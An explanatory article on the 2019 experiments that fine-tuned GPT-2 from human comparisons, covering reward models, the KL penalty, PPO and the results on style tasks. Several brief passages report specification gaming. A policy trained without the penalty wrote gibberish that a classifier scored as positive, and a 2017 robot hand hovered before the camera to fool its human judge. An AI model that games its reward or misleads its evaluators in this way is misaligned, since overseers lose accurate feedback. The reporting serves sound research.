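# Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences: The 2019 Experiments on Style and Summarization

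## What were the 2019 experiments, and why were they run?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, the company's 2019 language model, on people's judgments of its writing. Paid workers compared samples of the model's output, and the researchers used their choices to train it on four tasks, two requiring a particular style of prose and two requiring summaries. The paper, by Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, came out on 18 September 2019 and was revised in January 2020. OpenAI published a shorter account for general readers, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, the day after the paper first came out.

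The approach is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use it to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) counts the 2019 paper as the initial work on RLHF for large language models. That seems fair if the emphasis is on "large", because other researchers had already used human reactions to train translation and dialogue systems, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge, and a group led by Florian Böhm was learning from human evaluations of news summaries at the same time. The OpenAI team's contribution was to combine learning from human feedback with a large pretrained model, on several tasks and with far more computation.

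### Language models and GPT-2

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability and "of" a very low one. To produce text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats with the longer text. The probabilities come from training on a large body of writing. At each position, training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

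OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. As a rough filter for quality, the company chose pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening in a matching style, and on familiar topics about half of its samples were reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed the subject without warning, and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

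GPT-2 learned to do some tasks just from being trained to predict the next token. For example, internet users often write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary of a long post, so a model trained on many such posts tends to write a summary when "TL;DR" follows an article. Researchers call this zero-shot use, because the model gets no training on the specific task. GPT-2's zero-shot results on summarization and similar tasks were still well behind those of specialized systems.

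The 2019 experiments used a middle-sized version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. OpenAI had been releasing GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, out of concern about misuse, and released this one in August 2019, a month before the paper. The model was large for its time but small compared with GPT-3, which followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters.

### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

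A developer who wants something more specific from a language model can train it further on examples of the desired output, which is called supervised fine-tuning. For instance, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews will write reviews for a given product category and star rating.

Supervised training needs a collection of good examples, which doesn't exist for many tasks. Ziegler and colleagues stress another weakness. During training the model always continues text that a human wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, so one early mistake can lead to situations the examples never covered. This becomes more likely as the output or conversation gets longer, and the examples don't show how to recover.

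In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. For example, a program can learn an Atari game by playing it, with the points it wins as the reward, without ever being shown a correct move. When applied to a language model, the same procedure trains on text the model has generated, so it can penalize the mistakes the model actually makes.

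Unlike a game, prose has no built-in score, and nobody can write down a formula for "vividly descriptive" or "a good summary". Researchers who applied reinforcement learning to language had mostly used automatic metrics instead. For summaries the usual one was ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a human. A summary that swaps the names of the culprit and the victim can therefore score very well, while an accurate paraphrase in different words can score poorly. In a 2017 paper that Ziegler and colleagues quote, Romain Paulus and two co-authors concluded that training on ROUGE alone can be "detrimental to the model quality".

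Each of the main training runs in 2019 went through two million outputs, too many for people to grade individually. The researchers instead asked people about a small share of outputs, trained a second network to predict their judgments, and used its predictions as the reward.

### The 2017 work on robots and games

The method came from an earlier project involving several of the same people. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them access to the real score. A person watched two clips of the program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. A network learned a reward from these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the program to maximize it. With 700 comparisons the simulated robots did nearly as well as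 robots trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons the Atari players made real progress in most of the seven games, but in Qbert the program never got past the first level. The best-known result was a backflip, which a one-legged simulated robot learned from 900 comparisons in under an hour of human time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the result was much less elegant. Two of the failures matter for the later work. In one test the researchers replaced the human with an automatic judge that used the game's real score, and collected its comparisons only at the start of training. A program playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. In another case, a robot hand meant to grasp an object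 learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it looked to the human judge as if it had a grip.

### How the project moved to text

Christiano had wanted to apply the method to language from early on. In mid-2017 Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2, helped him build a prototype using LSTMs, an older type of neural network that carries a running memory from one word to the next. It did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving, who joined OpenAI at about the same time, was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the right place to study these questions. He wanted to begin with human feedback and then go further. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and its first project led to the 2019 paper. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but it took much longer, partly because the team had to build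 its tools for handling large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

Some of the people involved have since made a stronger claim about the connection with GPT-2. Amodei and Brown left OpenAI and helped found a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, one of them calls human feedback "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models had not been smart enough for it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, Amodei similarly told an interviewer that the technique did not work on models the size of GPT-1, GPT-2's 2018 predecessor, and that this made the larger models necessary.

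The human feedback project probably needed a model like GPT-2 and was one of several reasons for building it. The disappointing LSTM prototype fits the story that GPT-2 was built for the project, but that story comes from members of the safety team looking back years later. In the same conversation, another co-founder gives a second reason for the scaling work, the wish to forecast AI progress. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it presented the model as a direct scale-up of GPT-1 and did not mention human feedback. The question of why GPT-2 was built is sensitive because critics have since argued that research of this kind sped up AI development more than it made AI safer.

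### The stated reasons

In 2019, OpenAI gave mainly safety reasons for the experiments. Earlier work on learning from preferences had been limited to games and simulations, where human values rarely come up. People can judge a simulated backflip by eye, whereas they use words to explain what they mean by fairness or honesty. OpenAI said it aimed to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans", and gave "don't lie" as an example of a criterion that could be included in training through reward learning in language.

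The researchers also had two proposals in mind, both meant for a time when AI systems do work that people can't check unaided. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of a model, and the model then learns from the combined answers. In debate, two models argue against each other and a human judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe the goal of debate as reducing the problem of spotting misaligned behavior to a manageable one.

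Both proposals depend on models that can use language and learn from human judgments of it, and in 2018 neither had such models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), where their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. They wrote that they wanted to try debate in natural language, with real people, as soon as possible.

The GPT-2 experiments were preparation for such a test. They used neither debate nor amplification, and Ziegler and colleagues thought language models were unlikely to be ready for either in full generality. The researchers also said they expected the work to make models more capable, because they thought neither supervised training nor rewards such as ROUGE could fix the errors they cared about.

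### The four tasks

For the style tasks, the model received a short excerpt from BookCorpus, a collection of several thousand unpublished books, and wrote the next sentence or so. In the sentiment task, the workers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation. In the descriptiveness task, they picked the most vividly descriptive one, under instructions to count only physical details, such as how a scene looks or smells. Since GPT-2 had been trained on web pages, the team first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus with supervised learning so that its output would read like a novel.

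The summarization tasks used two existing data sets. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary, and CNN/Daily Mail consists of news articles with summary points from the two outlets. The team cut each text to at most 500 tokens, put "TL;DR:" after it and let the model continue. In the main experiments, the team used only the posts and articles from these data sets for training and kept the human-written summaries for comparison afterwards.

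| Task | Source of the texts | Length of text given | Length of output | Labels for the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | BookCorpus | 32 to 64 tokens | 24 tokens | 5,000 |
| Physical description | BookCorpus | 32 to 64 tokens | 24 tokens | 5,000 |
| Reddit summaries | TL;DR | up to 500 tokens | up to 75 tokens | 60,000 |
| News summaries | CNN/Daily Mail | up to 500 tokens | up to 75 tokens | 60,000 |

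Each label in the last column records a worker's choice of the best of four outputs after reading the text. Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of data, supplied the workers, or labelers. The style tasks require much less reading than summarization, since the labeler sees only a short excerpt and four continuations of about a sentence each. To choose among four summaries, a labeler has to read the whole article, check each summary against it, and then decide whether a small error is worse than a missing point, for example. But the style comparisons were not clear-cut either. When Ziegler and colleagues labeled comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on both sentiment and Reddit summaries, compared with the 25% expected from random picks.

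On the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to clearly improve the model. Labelers preferred its continuations to those it wrote before preference training for 88% of excerpts on the sentiment task and 86% on the description task. After 60,000 comparisons on the summarization tasks, labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, although the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text.

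## How are human choices turned into a trained model?

The researchers used the same procedure for all four tasks. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, and the researchers trained a second network, called the reward model, to predict those picks. GPT-2 then trained on its own outputs, with the reward model's scores as the reward. In some runs, which Ziegler and colleagues call online, labelers also judged new outputs during this last stage, and the researchers retrained the reward model as the labels came in.

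The model receives a text, x, and produces an output, y. The reference model, ρ (rho), is GPT-2 as it was before preference training, and it stays fixed. The policy, π, starts as an exact copy of ρ and is the network that training changes. Each of them gives an output a probability, ρ(y|x) or π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products get very small. For example, a 24-token continuation whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about one in 17 million. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The logarithms here are natural, so their unit is the nat.

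### Picking the best of four

The team got more information from each reading of an article by showing four summaries instead of two. Picking the best of four gives three comparisons, because the chosen summary is preferred to each of the others, but it doesn't show how those others rank among themselves.

An earlier version of the project asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a pick, because it indicates how good an output is and how much better it is than another. But people found it hard to make such fine distinctions consistently. Two good labelers would often use the scale differently, so the team had to convert one person's numbers to match another's. Labelers also adjusted their standards during training as the policy changed and they got used to its new outputs, so a 7 late in a run could mean something different from a 7 at the start.

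Ratings also made careless workers harder to catch. Scale AI tested its workers with questions that trusted labelers had already answered. If most of the correct ratings are 7 or 8, a worker can do well by answering 7 or 8 every time without reading the text. When workers instead choose one of four outputs, random picks match the trusted answer only a quarter of the time.

The team lost little by switching to comparisons, which were almost as useful as absolute numbers in experiments on synthetic tasks. The preference for comparisons has lasted. In the Stanford course *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning*, Yang recommends them, arguing that human ratings are noisy and poorly calibrated. One drawback is that a choice among four summaries doesn't show whether they were good or bad.

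### Training the reward model

The reward model takes the text and the output together and produces a single number, the score r(x, y). Scoring text requires knowledge of language, so the team built the reward model from a copy of ρ and changed only the last step. At every token, this version of GPT-2 computes 1,280 numbers, which it normally uses to predict the next token. The reward model instead computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers at the last token. The weights in this sum start out random, so the scores mean nothing until training begins.

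To compare the scores with a labeler's pick, the researchers convert them into probabilities:

probability of picking output i = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

The higher an output's score compared with the other three, the more likely it is to be the predicted pick. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is then:

loss = −log(probability of the output that the labeler picked)

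Suppose the four outputs score 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, and the labeler picks the first. The exponentials are about 3.32, 1.35, 0.61 and 1.11, which add up to 6.38. The first output has a probability of 3.32 / 6.38, or 0.52, and the loss is 0.65. A reward model that gave all four the same score would have a loss of 1.39. If the labeler had picked the third output, which had a probability of only 0.10, the loss would have been 2.35.

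Training changes the parameters slightly after each small batch of labels. In the example, it pushes the first output's score up with a strength of 0.48, the total probability the model had given to the other three. It pushes their scores down with strengths of 0.21, 0.10 and 0.17, so the highest-scoring of the three drops most. When the model already predicts the human's choice with near certainty, the scores hardly change.

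The equation in the paper lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, it would train the reward model to give the labelers' favorites the lowest scores. The omission is almost certainly a typo, since the trained models moved in the direction labelers wanted. Yang's lecture includes the minus sign in its version for two outputs.

The loss suits judgments on which careful people disagree, because it doesn't require counting the minority's choices as mistakes. If 60% of labelers would pick the first output, the reward model minimizes its average loss by giving that output a probability of 0.6.

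The team went through the labels only once, because the reward model has 774 million parameters and could easily memorize a few thousand choices without learning what they have in common. The style runs used 8 labels per update, so 5,000 labels allowed 625 updates. The summarization runs used 32 labels per update, so 60,000 labels allowed 1,875. The updates shrink to zero over this single pass, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a detailed study of the code that OpenAI released with the paper.

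The scores must be normalized before they can serve as a reward. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and two equally good reward models can have quite different averages. The researchers therefore sampled many outputs from the reference model ρ, scored them, and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. For example, if the raw scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, the code multiplies every score by 0.25 and subtracts 0.5, which turns a raw 6 into a 1. A normalized score of 0 equals the average for ρ's outputs, and a score of 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above that average.

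Labelers on the style tasks saw only continuations with a period between the 16th and 24th token, cut off at that period. During reinforcement learning, a continuation without such a period automatically got a score of −1, which, because of the rescaling, was one standard deviation below the average. The summaries had a similar rule, with a line break between the 55th and 75th token.

### The penalty for moving away from the reference model

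The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. Its reward is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The logarithm measures how much more likely the output has become since training began. If the policy still gives the output its original probability, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence from the reference model, written KL(π, ρ), so this term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

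Suppose an output scores r = 1.5, β is 0.1, and the log ratio is 6 nats, which means the policy is about 400 times as likely as the reference model to write this output. Then R = 1.5 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.9. If a second output scores 1.2 but has a log ratio of only 1, then R = 1.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.1, so training favors the second output.

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, because a policy that always writes the same sentence gives that sentence a far higher probability than ρ does and so incurs a large penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. In the style tasks, the penalty is also part of the task's definition, because the labelers judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

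The team tested what happens without it. Here they replaced the human labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to rate how positive a text is. One prompt ended with "He had given her so much and she".

| Model | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | "had no idea how to release that gift, but she knew" |
| Trained without the penalty | "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" |
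| Trained with a bonus for variety instead | "initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly" |

The classifier rated the output of both trained models 99.97% positive on average. It had been trained on real reviews, in which words like "love" and "easily" suggest praise, and this training did not require it to distinguish a string of such words from a sentence. The model trained without the penalty also ignored the prompt. The paper shows two samples for each of three unrelated prompts, and all six are the same string of words.

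The last row of the table shows that a bonus for variety (an entropy bonus) made the samples differ from one another, but they were still gibberish. So variety alone does not explain why the penalty works. Staying near natural language also matters, at least when the reward comes from a classifier like this one.

### Where the penalty came from

Ziegler and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier papers led by Natasha Jaques. The first, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. Because a few written rules can't capture everything that makes a melody good, the researchers kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the new one for moving away from it. The rules could then correct the melodies while most of the musical knowledge still came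 from data. Listeners rated the results as clearly more pleasing than the original network's melodies. When used to design drug-like molecules, the method also raised the share that were chemically valid.

*Sequence Tutor* also shows why the penalty contains π as well as ρ. In the simplest variant, the network got extra reward for notes to which the original network gave high probability. The best strategy under that reward is to play the single best note every time. The full KL penalty adds a term, −log π, that rewards the network for spreading its probability over several notes. Penalties of this form were already known in control theory as KL control. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, credit Jaques's team with first using one to preserve what a sequence model had learned in pretraining.

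In the second paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to dialogue. They trained chatbots on signs of how people had reacted to earlier bots, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the conversation. The new bot learned from a fixed collection of conversations and couldn't test new replies, so it risked overestimating replies for which there was little data. The penalty kept it close to realistic replies, much as the OpenAI team wanted to keep its policy where the reward model was reliable. The OpenAI team mainly changed the learning algorithm and the source of the reward, which was now a model trained on explicit comparisons. Both of Jaques's papers had used variants of Q-learning, which estimates the value of every possible next step.

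### The best possible policy

For a given reward model and a given β, there is an exact formula for the policy with the highest average reward R:

π_best(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

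The derivation, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also sets out, takes only a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r = β log(π_best / ρ) + β log Z

Putting this into the definition of R for any policy π makes ρ cancel:

R = r − β log(π / ρ) = β log Z − β log(π / π_best)

The last term, averaged over the outputs of π, is β times the KL divergence KL(π, π_best). This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The average reward is therefore at most β log Z, and only π_best reaches that maximum.

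Suppose only two outputs are possible. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their scores are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The first output keeps its weight of 0.9, since exp(0) is 1. The second gets 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The average reward for this policy is 0.25 after the penalty. Keeping the original probabilities would give 0.10, and always writing the higher-scoring output would give −0.15, because the penalty of 0.5 × 2.3 nats would be larger than the score of 1.

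Lowering β to 0.1 makes the best policy in this example write the second output more than 99.9% of the time. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, no matter how unnatural it is, which is consistent with the gibberish in the table above.

In the formula, a one-point increase in score offsets the penalty for 1/β nats of log ratio. The team used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. An improvement of one standard deviation could therefore offset the penalty for up to 10 nats for news and up to 33 for Reddit, so the Reddit model could move much further from GPT-2's natural output for the same gain.

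Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to see how close their training came to the optimum when the review classifier supplied the reward. They sampled many continuations from ρ and weighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the best achievable score. This works only for policies that stay fairly close to ρ, since otherwise the outputs that are likely under π_best almost never appear in ρ's samples. After two million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the trained policy was still well short of the optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the goal of the training, which the 2019 models probably did not reach. Later researchers used the same formula to derive direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

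### Training the policy with PPO

No one can calculate π_best directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. The team instead moved the policy toward π_best in small steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017.

In each round, the policy generates a batch of outputs, 1,024 for the style tasks or 512 for summaries. The program computes each output's reward and subtracts the reward predicted by the value function, a small extra part of the policy network that learns to make this prediction from the text so far. The difference is called the advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It goes over each batch four times before the policy generates a new one. Training on two million outputs takes about 1,950 rounds for the style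 tasks and 3,900 for summaries.

Advantages are noisy, and a large step based on a few lucky outputs could ruin the policy. PPO therefore limits how much a single batch can change the policy. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the batch. Once the ratio of new to old has moved more than 20% in the favorable direction, the token stops contributing to the policy update. For example, if a token with a positive advantage started with a probability of 0.10, it stops contributing once its probability passes 0.12.

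PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its most recent version, but thousands of small updates could still take it far from the original model. The KL penalty discourages that drift by measuring the policy against the original model throughout training.

The two parts of R also arrive at different times. The reward model can only score a finished output, so its score comes at the last token. The penalty can be split up because the log ratio of a whole output is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. The code applies each token's share of the penalty at that token, which gives the policy immediate feedback on where it has drifted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this arrangement as the usual one.

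Hugging Face illustrates it with the three-token response ", he would". After one update, the policy's log probabilities for the tokens differ from the reference model's by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, and the finished response scores 0.4. With β = 0.15, the starting value in the released code, the three rewards should be +0.05, +0.01 and 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30. The first two tokens earn a small bonus because they have become less likely than under the reference model, and the third pays a penalty because it has become more likely. The post's own illustration omits the minus sign and adds β times the difference, which would reward the policy for drifting. (The team did once train a model with this sign reversed by accident.)

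The scores at the last token also count in full for every earlier token. Many reinforcement learning programs discount later rewards, but the 2019 team set the discount factor to 1, which means no discount. That makes sense here because the opening words of a summary affect its quality as much as the final ones.

### Adjusting the strength of the penalty

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. A policy with a higher KL divergence has moved further from the original model, and it can score higher simply because it has lost more of that model's naturalness.

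For the style tasks, the team therefore chose the KL divergence in advance and let the program adjust β to reach it. The target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for physical description. Spread over 24 tokens, 10 nats means that a typical token in the policy's output is about 1.5 times as likely as it was under the reference model. After each batch, the program computes the relative error and updates β:

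error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9. The error is 0.5, which the program cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 6.6 nats, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1%. If the policy is too close to the reference model, β falls in the same way. The limit on the error means β can change by at most 2% per step, so it takes about 35 steps to double. That is slow enough that noise in a single batch has little effect, but fast compared with a run of nearly 2,000 batches.

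### Why the reward model and the policy are separate networks

The reward model and the policy both start as copies of ρ, and the team tried several times to combine them in a single network with two outputs. This would have saved computation, since the network could process each text once for both purposes. The researchers also hoped it would improve the reward model, which would learn from the policy's training as well as from the labels. A reward model that grew stronger along with the policy might also be harder to exploit.

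The researchers could not get a single network to work as both policy and reward model, which they attribute to an imbalance in the data. The reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy trained on two million outputs, over 30 times as many. With only one pass through the labels, the policy's training dominates the shared parameters, and the network gets worse at predicting human choices. Many passes would counteract this, but the network would then memorize the labels. With separate networks, the reward model can train briefly on its small data set and stop. For the same reason, the researchers started each new reward model from ρ rather than from the partly trained policy.

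### How later researchers judge the KL penalty

The penalty has outlasted many details of the 2019 setup. Lambert calls it the most popular way, as of 2026, to keep a model from changing too much in this kind of training. Since 2025, several groups have examined how a program should estimate the KL divergence and where the estimate should go.

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible outputs, so programs estimate it from samples. The 2019 code uses the log ratio, log(π/ρ), which researchers now call k1. A popular alternative, k3, adds ρ/π − 1 to k1. It has the same average as k1 but usually varies less from sample to sample. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, as the 2019 code does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it with the rest of the loss. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, adds k3 to the loss.

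Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence usually gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate itself is correct on average. The clearest case is k1, where the reference model's probability drops out of the derivative because it doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. The remaining term pushes down the probability of every sampled output, whether or not the policy has drifted. Because probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel on average, and the penalty adds only noise. The correct gradient must account for how changing the policy changes which outputs it writes, and placing k1 in the reward does this. The criticism doesn't apply to the 2019 release. Tang and Munos list it among the programs that differentiate the estimate, but Hugging Face's study of the code shows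 that the penalty is in the reward.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, proved that k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient and that k3 in the loss only approximates it. The approximation is good while the policy is close to the reference model and poor elsewhere. In the earlier example of an output with a log ratio of 6, the correct method pushes the output's probability down with a strength of 6. With k3 in the loss, the strength is just under 1 and hardly increases however far the policy drifts. For an output that has become much less likely, k3's correction is too strong. At a log ratio of −6, its strength is about 400 instead of 6. Liu and colleagues trace the practice of putting the penalty in the reward mainly to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, though the 2019 project had already done it.

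Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and putting k3 in the reward made training collapse. Training was stable with either k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward, but k1 in the reward produced better models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training material.

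These results support the way the 2019 team applied the penalty more than they support having one. In the mathematics experiments, the reward came from checking the answer, which is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and weaker penalties gave better results. The proofs also assume that the policy trains only on outputs it has just generated. PPO goes over each batch four times, so after the first pass the outputs come from a slightly outdated policy. Liu and colleagues note that PPO's probability ratio corrects for this automatically when the penalty is part of the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out which correction each variant of the penalty needs for outdated outputs in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

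PPO may be easier to replace than the KL penalty. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) call PPO's treatment of the KL constraint "ad-hoc" and derive a method from Q-learning that builds the constraint in from the start. Their method is closer to Jaques's original papers than PPO is. On summarization and short dialogues, it matched PPO at maximizing the same penalized reward, and another language model acting as judge preferred its outputs.

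## How many human comparisons did the style tasks need?

About 5,000 comparisons per task were enough to make GPT-2's continuations clearly happier or more descriptive, and 20,000 brought no measurable further gain. The researchers' trial run with an automatic judge took more comparisons than the human-judged tasks did.

### A rehearsal with a simulated labeler

The judge was the same Amazon review classifier that supplied the reward in the test without a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had trained it on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. They used its log odds that a text is positive as the reward, where 0 means an even chance, 2.2 means 90% and 4.6 means 99%. Because they knew the true reward, they could measure how much reward the policy lost by learning from comparisons.

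The team trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in two ways. In the first, PPO received the classifier's score for every output. In the second, the team used the classifier only to simulate a labeler, always choosing the continuation with the higher score, and trained a reward model on a limited number of these choices. All runs aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats, and the team repeated each with five random seeds.

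With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, training on the learned reward did nearly as well as training on the true reward. Training directly on the true reward uses two million scores, so the reward model needed only 1% to 3% as many queries. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes led to faster progress than the true one. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same effect with games and robots in 2017.

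Direct training was not a very demanding benchmark, since it was still well short of the computed optimum after two million outputs. Longer runs closed most of that gap, so part of the shortfall came from too little reinforcement learning, which more labels would not have fixed.

In the same experiment, loosening the penalty let the policy move further from the reference model, which raised its reward but made its text less natural. Rewards were still rising at KL divergences so large that the researchers could not estimate the optimum.

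### The two human tasks

For the tasks trained on human comparisons, the team used the 774-million-parameter model, with KL targets of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description. Six nats over 24 tokens is a small change, since a typical token becomes only about 1.3 times as likely as before fine-tuning.

The researchers also adjusted the starting model to favor likely tokens. They divided its raw scores for the next token by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. A token that was twice as likely as another, for example, became 2.7 times as likely. This usually gives cleaner text, so the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with a somewhat improved GPT-2.

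For the sentiment task, labelers were instructed to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood implied by the events. They were to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was cheerful. For the description task, they were to judge how many physical details a continuation contained and how vivid those details were. Labelers also studied about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled, so the written instructions do not fully define either task.

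Here is one pair of samples from each task:

| Task | Situation in the excerpt | Before preference training | After 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Three people reach the counter of a police station, where a constable is busy with papers | "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" asked the one in charge. | The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them. |
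| Physical description | Ailia fears that the journey is unsafe and looks back for pursuers | There were no signs of anyone. "It is safe enough," Ailios said. | Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight. Her body was tense. |

The paper prints nine random continuations per model for each task, and they suggest that the fine-tuned models relied on a few stock devices. On the sentiment task, seven of the nine fine-tuned continuations contain some form of the word "smile", while none of the original model's do. On the description task, all nine fine-tuned continuations mention a part of the body, most often the eyes or the head, compared with only one of the original model's. The instructions called for details of how a scene looks, sounds or smells, but these samples describe little of the setting beyond moonlight, a door and a street. Nine samples are too few for firm conclusions,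 but a pattern this simple would be easy to learn from few labels.

### What the labelers preferred

To compare two models, the team drew 1,024 excerpts from the part of BookCorpus set aside for testing. Each model wrote two continuations per excerpt, and three labelers each picked the best of the four, shown in random order. A model won the excerpt if at least two labelers picked one of its continuations. Two equally good models would each win about 50% of the excerpts.

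The model in the table below had trained on 5,000 offline labels, meaning that labelers had only judged outputs of the reference model.

| Opponent of the 5,000-label model | Share won, sentiment | Share won, description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before preference training | 88% | 86% |
| Model trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Model trained on 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
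| Model trained on 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

The majority rule makes the wins look somewhat larger than individual votes would. If all excerpts were alike and the labelers voted independently, labelers who each chose the fine-tuned model 78% of the time would give it a majority on 88% of excerpts. A 78% preference is still large, especially from noisy judges. When labelers compared four sentiment continuations from the reference model alone, two labelers picked the same one only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance.

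The best argument for using human labels is probably that the model trained on them beat the one trained on the review classifier. Labelers preferred the human-trained model on about three-quarters of the excerpts, even though it had only 5,000 labels and the classifier could score millions of outputs automatically. In the printed samples, several continuations from the classifier-trained model read like bits of reviews dropped into a novel, with characters who are "really impressed" or who love the whole room. The reason for the preference may be that a happy scene in a story is positive in a different way from a product review. The comparison does favor the human-trained model, though, because the judges came from the same pool of workers who had trained it.

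The last two rows are close to ties. With 1,024 excerpts, the random choice of excerpts alone could move a result near 50% by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so even 47% is compatible with no difference. Luck in training adds more uncertainty. Two runs with the same labels can produce policies of different quality, and the team had no estimate of how different, so the paper's graph of these results has no error bars. The simulated experiment could run five seeds because its labels were free. Luck is unlikely to explain wins of 88% and 86% on two separate tasks, but it could hide a modest benefit from more labels or from online collection.

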